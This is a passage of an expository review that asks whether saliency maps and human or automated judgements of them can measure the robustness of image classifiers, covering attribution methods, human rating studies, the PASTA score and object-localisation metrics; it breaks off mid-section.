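# Whether qualitative interpretability judgements can be turned into objective robustness measures for vision classifiers

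## Saliency maps, kinds of robustness, and what a robustness measure must do

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns images to a fixed set of categories. Researchers usually draw the map as a heatmap and judge it by eye. If the bright area covers the object, the classifier seems sound; if it covers the background or scatters over the whole frame, something seems wrong. Robustness is a different property, namely how well a classifier's predictions hold up when the images change. Researchers have tried several ways to turn the visual judgement into a number, sometimes hoping that the number would also measure robustness.

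Suppose two classifiers each label 90% of a set of test photographs correctly, and both label one photograph "gazelle". The first classifier's saliency map highlights a compact patch on the animal, while the second's highlights specks scattered over the animal, grass and sky. The maps alone don't establish that the first classifier is more robust, even though its prediction appears to rest on the gazelle and the other's on stray pixels. That conclusion may be correct, but it assumes that the maps reflect what the classifiers used, that the maps differ because of the classifiers and not the attribution method (the procedure that produced the maps), and that a prediction based on the animal is harder to change. A score computed from saliency maps may describe the map, the attribution method or the classifier, and it can measure the classifier's robustness only if it describes the classifier.

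### How attribution methods work

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides an image classifier into a backbone, which turns the image into numerical features, and a head, which turns the features into a prediction. The head computes a number called a logit for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of "gazelle" can therefore rise merely because the logit for "antelope" has fallen, so many attribution methods start from the logit instead. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred logits for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

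The simplest method is the input gradient, the derivative of the logit with respect to every pixel value, which takes a single backward pass to compute. Near a given image, the logit is roughly a linear function, S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient. A large entry in w marks a pixel where a tiny change moves the logit a lot. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues plotted the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's three colour channels.

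Raw gradient maps tend to be speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) proposed averaging the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. With noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and about 50 copies, the specks largely disappear and the object stands out. The second classifier in the gazelle example might therefore acquire a clean map without any change to its weights. It is unclear whether the specks were an error. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, though they favoured the view that the derivatives fluctuate meaninglessly at small scales. The survey *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites a later analysis by Seo and colleagues, who concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function.

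A gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. This function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input and accounts for the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, and collects gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

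IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the image and at the baseline. In practice a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Because each pixel's score is multiplied by its distance from the baseline, a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline whatever its role, so the map for a black ball on a white background leaves out the ball.

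Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) let the signal through each ReLU only where the unit was active on the forward pass and the returning gradient is positive. This discards evidence against the unit under study and produces sharp pictures, but the result is no longer a true gradient, as they pointed out.

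Grad-CAM works deeper in the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, that record where in the image various learned patterns occur. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the logit's gradient over each grid Aᵏ to obtain a weight αₖ, add up the weighted grids and set negative values to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

For VGG-16, a standard network of the time, the Grad-CAM map has 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the image. A map this coarse cannot show single-pixel speckle, whichever classifier it comes from. A variant, Guided Grad-CAM, recovers detail by multiplying the stretched map by the guided backpropagation map.

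Masking methods need no gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early version that covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) use thousands of random masks instead. They make each mask by enlarging a small grid of zeros and ones with soft edges, then multiply it with the image to darken some regions. If the soft edges are ignored, a pixel's score is the average probability of the class over all masks that leave the pixel visible (*Explaining by Removing*, 2020). The procedure works on any classifier that accepts an image and returns a score.

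### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well a saliency map reflects what the classifier used, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects the classifier to use. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, calls it dangerous to conflate the two. Its example is a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify a model's decisions. The reasons it generates can be convincing but may have nothing to do with the decision.

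Faithfulness and plausibility can differ just as easily in images. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that labels a photograph "car" because of the road. A map that highlights the road is faithful, but a test that rewards overlap with the car would penalize it. A map that highlights the car would look better but misrepresent what the classifier used. *EvalAttAI* (2023) warns that plausible maps can mislead in this way, but also notes that robust classifiers tend to produce more plausible maps. This tendency is the main reason to suspect that the gazelle inference has some merit.

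### Kinds of robustness

Adversarial robustness has a geometric definition. For an image x, it is the distance to the nearest image to which the classifier assigns a different class. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write this as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ such that class(x + r) ≠ class(x)

and obtain one number per classifier by dividing each distance by the size of the image, ‖x‖, and averaging over images. For a linear classifier with two classes, which decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the distance is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. For deep networks the DeepFool algorithm approximates the classifier as linear at the current image, steps to the approximate boundary and repeats until the class changes. The change it finds need not be the smallest. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) checks whether these changes meet the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest one must, and finds that they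 often do not, so DeepFool can overstate the distance.

The linear formula shows a gap in the gazelle inference. The gradient of f is w, whatever the value of b, so two linear classifiers with the same w but different b have identical gradient maps on every image. The distances from a given image to their decision boundaries generally differ, however. A gradient map shows how the score responds to each pixel, but not how far the score must fall before the class changes.

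Accuracy cannot replace a direct measurement of robustness either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared two networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. GoogLeNet made fewer errors than CaffeNet (31.3% against 42.6%), but smaller changes to the image were enough to alter its predictions, on average 0.19% of the image's size against 0.27% for CaffeNet.

Most benchmarks report robust accuracy instead of distance. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under every allowed change up to a stated size, so an image counts only if its nearest differently classified neighbour lies beyond that limit. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a common limit lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Computing the exact share is intractable in general, so researchers run attacks, which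 are searches for a change that causes an error. An attack can miss such a change, so *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) treats the result as an upper bound. It runs four different attacks in sequence, a combination called AutoAttack, because a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

The best-known way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on images altered to cause errors. It usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% ordinary accuracy. Across the CIFAR-10 models for the limit of 8, ordinary accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of a conventionally trained network with the same or a closely related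 architecture. So when researchers compare the saliency maps of adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers, the classifiers usually differ in accuracy too.

Corruption robustness is accuracy when there is no attacker but the images have noise, blur, compression or similar damage. Croce and colleagues average this accuracy over types and severities of damage. Out-of-distribution robustness is accuracy on images of a different kind from the training set, such as sketches for a classifier trained on photographs.

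Another kind of robustness is resistance to shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data without being part of what the label means. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. It did well on held-out search results but reached only 82% accuracy on a further test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and after the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on that test rose to 90%. The maps helped to expose the weakness, but a person had to recognise it. Faces and hair are part of the person, so a score for how much of the map falls on the person would not have revealed the problem.

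None of these properties guarantees another. For example, a classifier that identifies cows by the grass beneath them might withstand a lot of blur and still fail on a cow on a beach.

### The stability of an explanation

"Robust" can also describe explanations rather than predictions. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, ask that explanations be "stable and robust", meaning that a minor change to the image should not change the explanation much. This property, explanation stability, can be high when the robustness of the prediction is low. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 misclassified it, assigning more than 99.99% probability to "airliner" and almost none to either animal. They found that Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat classes still fell on the right animals, and presented this as evidence of Grad-CAM's robustness to adversarial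 noise.

The opposite also occurs. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image gradually, by a total amount too small for a person to notice. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply.

### Four requirements

A number used to measure a classifier's robustness must be repeatable, track robustness, be independent of the attribution method, and be hard to game.

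Repeatability means that a second run gives the same result. RISE and SmoothGrad both draw random samples, so their maps vary a little from run to run, and drawing more samples reduces the variation. When people score the maps, display settings also affect repeatability. Smilkov and colleagues found that, without a cap on the highest values, a few extreme pixels can leave a gradient map almost entirely black. Two laboratories that used different caps would therefore show their raters different images of the same map.

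A measure tracks robustness if, across many classifiers, those with higher scores are also more robust when tested independently. An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues is promising but does not establish this. They showed 54 online workers saliency maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, using only images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to +2, the workers rated VGG-16 more reliable by 1.27 when they saw Guided Grad-CAM maps. The workers did learn something about the networks from the maps, but the experiment compared only two networks, and the property they detected was accuracy. Between GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, the more accurate network was less robust to adversarial attacks.

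The same experiment also gives evidence on whether scores are independent of the attribution method. With guided backpropagation maps of the same two networks, the rating fell from 1.27 to 1.00. If the choice of method can change a score, two classifiers may score differently because the method suits one architecture better. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) offers a partial remedy by running RISE alongside the other methods as a control, since RISE uses nothing from inside the network. The control helps to locate a discrepancy, but a score that ranks classifiers one way under Grad-CAM and another way under RISE still does not provide a single ranking.

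Resistance to gaming means that nobody can raise the score without changing the behaviour it stands for. Plausibility scores look vulnerable. In experiments on text classifiers, *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that training can push a model's attention weights, which people often read as explanations, towards human annotations without reducing accuracy. The models' behaviour may have changed in other respects, but such training does not aim to make predictions harder to change. Robust accuracy has a similar problem. Some defences leave the classifier with zero gradients, so attacks that follow the gradient fail, and measured robust accuracy rises even though the images that cause errors are as close to the originals as before. Croce and colleagues exclude such classifiers from their benchmark and invite outside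 researchers to design attacks against the rest.

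## Judging explanations by eye, and turning the judgements into data

Researchers have often supported a new attribution method with little more than a few convincing saliency maps. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, each of which introduced an explanation method for images or other data. In 33% of them, the only evaluation was anecdotal, meaning individual examples that looked reasonable. Quantitative tests appeared in 58% and studies with human subjects in 22%. Papers with only anecdotes became rarer over the period, while the share with human studies stayed at around a fifth. Even the quantitative tests often measured plausibility. Of the papers that had them, 73 measured only one property, often coherence, which is Nauta and colleagues'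 term for how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe.

### How the picture and the viewer shape the judgement

An author who runs a method on a thousand photographs and prints six of the maps can strongly influence what readers conclude. Nauta and colleagues warn that authors may cherry-pick such examples. Authors also choose how to draw the maps, such as which colour scale and threshold to use. Suppose the scores average 0.6 on a gazelle and 0.4 on the grass around it. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, the animal and the grass look much the same. If the software hides everything below 0.5, only the gazelle stands out, even though the classifier, the method and the scores are the same.

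Viewers' expectations can also affect their judgements. Nauta and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues, who showed that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any information about classes. Someone who sees a bird's outline under the label "bird" may take it as evidence that the classifier recognised the bird.

Expectations are especially misleading when the classifier relies on a shortcut. If a classifier labels a photograph "car" because of the road, people rating how much sense each map makes might give 1 out of 5 to a faithful map that highlights the road, and 5 to an unfaithful method's map that traces the outlines of the car. These ratings rank the two methods in the wrong order. If they are used to score the classifier instead, the 1 is fair but the 5 is far too high.

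Suppose the developers then retrain the classifier on cars parked on grass and sand until it relies on the car. The faithful map now highlights the car, and its rating rises to 5, while the unfaithful map and its rating do not change. A plausibility rating can therefore track reliance on a shortcut only if the map is faithful, and the rating does not show whether it is.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, put the influence of expectations into a formula. They propose that viewers first assume the classifier will answer as they would themselves. Viewers then compare the saliency map with the map they would have drawn:

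P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) · exp[−λ(1 − s_c)]

Here x is the image, e is the saliency map and c is a label the classifier might have chosen. P(c | x) is the viewer's belief in that label before seeing the map. s_c measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the map is to the one the viewer would draw for label c, and λ sets how quickly belief falls as similarity falls. For example, suppose a viewer gives "gazelle" a 73% chance and "fence" 27% before seeing the map. The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the viewer's gazelle drawing and 0.8 to the fence drawing. With λ = 2, the map raises the odds of "fence" over "gazelle" by a factor of about 2.7, so the viewer ends up thinking the two labels equally likely.

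To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, 59 of which ResNet-50, a standard network, had misclassified. One group of 41 people guessed which of two labels the network had chosen, and another 46 made the same guess while seeing a saliency map. Separate groups drew the regions they considered important for each label. People without a map guessed 73% of the time that the network had chosen the correct label. Across images, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often people who saw the maps guessed right. Part of this correlation comes from the initial beliefs, which the researchers took from the group without maps, but including the maps significantly improved the predictions. On average the maps raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, though they lowered it on 33 of the 89 images. The result suggests that people compare a map with their own idea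 of a good explanation even when their task is to work out what the classifier did.

### Ratings and their repeatability

The simplest way to record judgements is a rating scale. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, for instance, had people mark from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with statements about trust and satisfaction. To check whether different people interpret an explanation in the same way, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic:

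κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of maps and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. A rating with high agreement is repeatable but may still be wrong. Two raters who both expect a classifier to look at the car will agree that a map highlighting the road is bad, even if the map is accurate.

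A stricter test compares ratings with a known answer. The developers of TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a classifier is to a concept such as "striped", built one from pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. They trained one network on images whose captions always named the right class, so it could classify them by the caption alone, and another on images captioned with random words. They then tested the networks on images without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had relied mainly on the picture.

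Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps from one of these two networks, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. For each class and method, they saw four images with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales. Their ratings correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Workers were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever maps from one method led workers to the right answer, maps from the other did not, so whether the network appeared to use a shortcut depended on the method.

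The known answer in this test is approximate, because a network that does well without captions may still use them when they are present. The result also does not show whether the maps were unfaithful or the workers misread them, though either failure would prevent a person from finding the shortcut.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

In forward simulation, people predict the classifier's output from the explanation. Yang and colleagues' guessing task is an example, and it is also a forced choice, since people had to pick one of two labels. Every answer is then right or wrong, and it no longer matters that one person's 4 is another person's 3. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference between two probabilities:

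utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | without explanation)

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, applied forward simulation to a weakness of the classifier. Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that a classifier confidently gets wrong although people find them easy. The experiment mixed such photographs with ordinary ones that ResNet-50 had classified correctly or incorrectly. Of the 160 participants, 40 saw no explanation, 40 saw saliency maps, 40 saw example images from the two candidate classes, and 40 saw both maps and examples. Converted into probabilities for a typical participant and image category, the regression results give roughly these rates of correct prediction:

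| Photographs | No explanation | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 97% | 95% |
| Ordinary errors | 27% | 44% |
| Natural adversarial errors | 26% | 49% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the network was right. Saliency maps made them more suspicious, especially on the natural adversarial images. Folke and colleagues suggest that the maps showed the network responding to strange features. Example images helped less, raising the rate at which people spotted errors on natural adversarial images to about 35%, and showing them alongside the maps brought no improvement over the maps alone. These results are some of the better evidence that saliency maps carry information about a classifier's failures, but people who saw the maps still did no better than chance (50%) at identifying the errors.

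The size of the benefit also depends on which photographs go into the test. The classifier got about two thirds of the photographs in this test wrong. If the effects in the table carried over to a classifier that is right 90% of the time and makes only ordinary errors, the maps would make people slightly worse at predicting it. Better predictions on the errors would add about 1.6 percentage points to people's overall accuracy, but worse predictions on the other images would subtract about 2.3. Two classifiers with equally informative maps can thus receive different utility scores merely because one makes more mistakes, which makes the scores awkward to use for comparing classifiers.

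Forward simulation lowers a map's score when the map leads people to predict a label other than the classifier's, but it does not guarantee that the map is faithful. According to Yang and colleagues' formula, the map that best conveys a label is the one people would have drawn for it. A program could therefore outline the object that matches the classifier's prediction and score very well without any information about how the classifier reached that prediction. For the classifier that relies on the road, the program would outline the car, and people would correctly predict "car".

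### Different tasks give different rankings

Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, based their design on psychophysics, the experimental study of how perception changes with a stimulus. They asked 62 online workers to label faces as angry or happy from only the pixels with the highest saliency scores. The visible share rose in ten steps from 5% to 60% of the image, and workers could answer "I don't know". The scores came from the input gradient, guided backpropagation, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time.

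Workers named an emotion in 663 of 1,860 cases when the threshold left 6% of the pixels visible, and in every case when it left 60% visible. Between these extremes, guided backpropagation led to the most accurate labels and the plain gradient to the least accurate, with the widest gap at around 15% of the pixels. When Biessmann and Refiano fed the same masked faces to the classifier instead, no method was clearly better than the others. They concluded that tests without people do not capture what makes an explanation useful to people.

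Their experiment is weaker evidence about whether the maps were faithful. The classifier labelled about 59% of the faces correctly, while always answering "happy" would have been right for 61%, so it had learned little about emotions that a map could show. A more likely explanation is that guided backpropagation picked out pixels that form a recognisable face. It can do this with little help from training, since its maps barely change when researchers scramble a network's weights. Workers who saw these pixels also tended to repeat the classifier's mistakes more often. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as excessive trust in the algorithm, but those workers also chose "I don't know" less often, which gave them more chances to make the same mistakes.

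Kares and colleagues compared ratings, task performance and computed metrics in one experiment. They analysed responses from 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw maps from only one of three methods, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. LIME hides segments of an image, fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output and highlights the most influential segments. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw three photographs from an ImageNet class with their maps. They estimated what percentage of images in that class ResNet-50 classifies correctly, and predicted which of six further images it would get right.

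Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, but the errors in their estimates did. Estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with guided backpropagation and 21 with LIME. Participants found individual images hard to predict whichever maps they saw, and got between 37% and 40% of them wrong. Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven computed metrics, and Grad-CAM on two.

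Within a group, several metrics were also related to people's estimates in the opposite direction from the one expected. Researchers usually count explanation stability as a strength, yet with Grad-CAM and LIME, people made better estimates from the less stable maps. For Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, estimates were better, as expected, when a larger share of the map fell inside the object's bounding box, although Kares and colleagues note that an earlier study by Colin and colleagues found no such link.

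Some of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from the display. Its maps were laid over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's over a faint one and guided backpropagation's over none, though the original photograph also appeared above each map. There was no group without maps, so the experiment cannot show that any of the three methods helped. It does show that people can be equally satisfied with maps that lead to different levels of performance. Guided backpropagation came first when people had to recognise emotions from a few pixels, but behind Grad-CAM when they had to estimate a classifier's accuracy, so a claim that an attribution method did well "with humans" means little unless the task is specified.

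### Learning to predict human ratings

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to replace the raters with a model. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) built PASTA, which consists of a dataset of about 633,000 ratings and a score trained to predict them. Twenty-four annotators rated explanations from 20 methods, including saliency maps and explanations based on named concepts. They judged whether an explanation was consistent with how they would explain the predicted class, which is close to a definition of plausibility. They also answered questions about trust, ease of understanding and how much the explanation changed when the image did.

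PASTA scores a saliency map by using an existing image encoder to turn the photograph with its heatmap into a list of numbers. A small network then predicts the rating from these numbers and the class label. The best version reached a weighted kappa of 0.47 with the annotators' most common answer on the question about consistency, while individual annotators reached 0.85. The human figure is probably too high, since each annotator's own vote seems to count towards the most common answer, but the gap is wide. Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the score with an earlier benchmark that measured how closely maps matched human ones, and called the two rankings consistent. Both rankings put guided backpropagation last, but RISE scored clearly higher than Grad-CAM on the benchmark and marginally lower on PASTA.

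The PASTA score does not take the classifier's weights or its behaviour on other images as inputs, so a faithful method and an unfaithful one that produce the same picture for the same label must receive the same score. The score measures plausibility, which depends on what the 24 annotators expected. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain the annotators' biases. Because the score is trained on the most common of five votes, it also discards disagreement among the annotators.

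They tested what happens when a method aims for a high score, by mixing the PASTA score into the class probability with which RISE weights each mask:

weight = λ · (PASTA score) + (1 − λ) · (class probability)

With a moderate λ, the maps located objects slightly better. With λ = 1, which removes the classifier's output from the weight, the maps highlighted regions that had no basis in the classifier and left out others. In another experiment, the researchers used the score to choose the best-looking of several maps for each image. A measure of faithfulness was almost the same for the chosen maps (0.063) as for the average method (0.058). The researchers took this as evidence that maps can become more appealing without becoming less faithful. The result equally suggests that a map's appeal is a poor guide to its faithfulness.

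PASTA also shows how hard it is to score a classifier independently of the attribution method. Annotators generally preferred maps from ResNet-50 to maps from vision transformers, a newer type of network. Kazmierczak and colleagues suspect this is because ResNet-50 played a large part in the development of many attribution methods. They also used the score to compare four vision transformers of increasing size. The score fell with size for methods that use the network's internal activations, but not noticeably for methods that mask the image. The likely cause is a known artefact in the activations of large transformers, which puts bright spots in the background. Someone who used only activation-based maps might conclude that the larger classifiers relied on the wrong parts of the image.

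### Scoring the parts of a network

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated a forced-choice task about units instead of saliency maps. A unit is a single component of a network that responds to some visual pattern. In the human version of the task, a person sees images that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images activates it more. People succeed if they can work out what the unit responds to.

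The human data came from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which collected more than 130,000 responses from about 1,900 participants on 767 units in nine models. The study also found no meaningful relation between how easily people understood a unit and whether its activation had one clear, compact peak in the image, even though compactness makes a saliency map look convincing.

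*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaced the participants in this task with measures of image similarity. The machine interpretability score of Zimmermann and colleagues also does this, using DreamSim, a similarity function tuned to human judgements, to check whether the strongly activating new image resembles the strongly activating examples. A companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that the score reproduces the ranking of models from the human data. Because they didn't need to recruit people, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models that classified images better tended to have less interpretable units.

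Unlike PASTA, this score has correct answers determined by the network, because one of the two new images activates the unit more. It therefore describes something in the classifier and not only a picture. The score still depends on people's sense of which images look alike, so a unit that responds reliably to a faint texture people overlook will score badly.

The score may also be easy to game. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* proposes that developers could use an automatic measure of this kind to train more interpretable networks. Such training would reward units whose preferred images look alike, regardless of how the network uses those units. The score does not measure whether a prediction stays correct when the image changes. For example, a unit that responds to grass could score very well in a classifier that fails to recognise cows whenever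 they are on a beach.

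## Scoring saliency maps against annotated objects

People who rate saliency maps tend to prefer maps that highlight what they expect the classifier to use. A localisation metric fixes that expectation in advance as the object in the photograph. Annotators draw a box around the object or trace its outline, and a program measures how well the map matches the annotation. This takes little effort, and the same map and annotation always give the same score. But the annotation doesn't record which pixels the classifier used, so the score still measures plausibility.

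### The main metrics

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the simplest metric, the pointing game. A saliency map for a category known to be in the image scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies on an object of that category, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is hits / (hits + misses), averaged over categories. Because some maps are very coarse, a pixel up to 15 pixels outside the object also counts as a hit. The score doesn't depend on the classifier's prediction, so a map can score a hit on an image that the classifier gets wrong.

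The energy-based pointing game, which *Score-CAM* (2019) introduced, uses the whole map. If Sₚ is the saliency of pixel p, the score is the share of all saliency that falls inside the box:

mass = Σ(p in box) Sₚ / Σ(all p) Sₚ

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, apply the same ratio to exact outlines and call it "relevance mass accuracy". They also add a rank version. If the object covers K pixels, the score is the share of the K brightest pixels that lie on it. Both versions need a single non-negative value per pixel, but many methods produce three signed values, one per colour channel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the channels and reported the best one for each method and metric.

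Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. The program keeps only the pixels above a threshold, which gives a region R, and compares R with the annotated box B:

IoU = |R ∩ B| / |R ∪ B|

Suppose an 8 by 8 pixel saliency map has a 16-pixel box around the object. The brightest pixel lies in the box, so the map passes the pointing game. The box also contains 60% of the saliency, so the map scores 0.6 on mass. The thresholded region has 20 pixels, 12 of them in the box. Its union with the box has 20 + 16 − 12 = 24 pixels, so the IoU is 12/24 = 0.5, and the map fails a test that requires more than 0.5.

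*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) draws a tight box around the largest connected part of the highlighted region and passes the map if the box's overlap with the annotation is at least 0.5. A pass mark like this discards a lot of information. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that overlaps of 49.9% and 1% both score zero. An extended version of Choe and colleagues' paper, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), averages the results for pass marks of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

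The score also depends on the saliency threshold. Choe and colleagues found that a fixed threshold can make a method look better just because its maps are more spread out. They therefore use the threshold that maximises each method's score. Where outlines are available, they instead use pixel average precision, which combines results from all thresholds into one number.

### Object size and the choice of metric

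In the example, a uniform map would score 0.25 on mass, because the box fills a quarter of the image. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, correct for this by dividing the mass score by the object's share of the image. The result, which they call lift, is 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4 in the example. The correction can reverse a comparison. Their attribution method had a median mass score of 78.3% on everyday photographs and 4.8% on brain scans, but the objects filled 44% of the photographs on average, while the tumours filled about 3% of the scans. Median lift was 1.71 on the photographs and 2.31 on the scans.

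Different metrics also favour different kinds of map. IoU is higher for maps that cover the whole object, but Arras and colleagues note that a classifier may need only part of it. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of their method, which passes the output signal backwards through the network's positive connections. The contrastive version subtracts, for example, the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which leaves a small, distinctive area. With GoogLeNet, it scored 85.1% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs, against 79.3% for the plain version. But when the task was to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of images and the plain version on 38.7%.

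Scores on even a single metric can be hard to reproduce. *Score-CAM* reports that over 60% of its saliency falls inside the object's bounding box on 500 ImageNet images. *IS-CAM* (2020) reports about 43% for the same method on 2,000 ImageNet images, and all six methods it compares score between 42% and 44% on each of three networks. Random sampling is unlikely to explain a gap this large, so details of the set-up probably mattered more than the choice among these methods.

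Zhang and colleagues' results also show that it is difficult to rank classifiers this way. In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, an improved version of AlexNet beat VGG-16 by 78.6% to 76.0% with plain gradients, but lost by 78.7% to 80.0% with the contrastive method. The margins are small, but their order depends on the attribution method.

### The centre baseline

Photographers usually put their subject near the middle of the frame, so a map can score well without any information about the classifier or even the image. Choe and colleagues measured this with a baseline that gives every image the same map, a round Gaussian blob that is brightest at the centre. On ImageNet, the box derived from this map overlapped the object by at least half in 52.5% of images.

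Choe and colleagues compared the blob with class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM that weights the last layer's feature maps by the classifier's own weights. CAM averaged 63.5% over three networks, and the blob scored more than four fifths of that. On a dataset of bird photographs, the blob reached 59.7% and CAM 68.8%. Five later methods, each designed to make the maps cover more of the object, beat CAM's ImageNet average by at most 0.3 percentage points. Choe and colleagues attribute much of the earlier reported progress to differences in thresholds and in how much annotated data researchers had used to tune their methods.

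The pointing game has the same weakness. Always pointing at the centre was right 69.5% of the time on PASCAL VOC, slightly better than layer-wise relevance propagation on one of the networks (68.1%). Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results for a harder subset, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. On this subset, pointing at the centre scored 42.6% and the plain gradient scored between 57% and 61%. A localisation score of 60% may therefore be good or poor, depending on what a fixed map scores on the same images.

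### Why a low score is ambiguous

A localisation metric is a valid test of an attribution method only if the classifier uses the annotated object. It is a valid test of a classifier only if the map is faithful and the classifier ought to use the object. Photographs guarantee none of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that the map for one of two objects that often appear together, such as skis and ski poles, could highlight the other. They attributed this to the classifier, which had learned from the co-occurrence, but the pointing game recorded only a miss.

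Choe and colleagues show that a saliency map can score poorly even if it captures the evidence for a label perfectly. Their example is a duck on water. Suppose a map gives each patch the probability that a photograph containing such a patch is labelled "duck": 0.9 for the head, 0.7 for the water and 0.5 for the feet, which are often out of sight. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. They prove that a threshold can recover the object exactly only if every part of the object is at least as strong evidence for the label as every part of the background.

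The possible combinations of classifier and map look like this:

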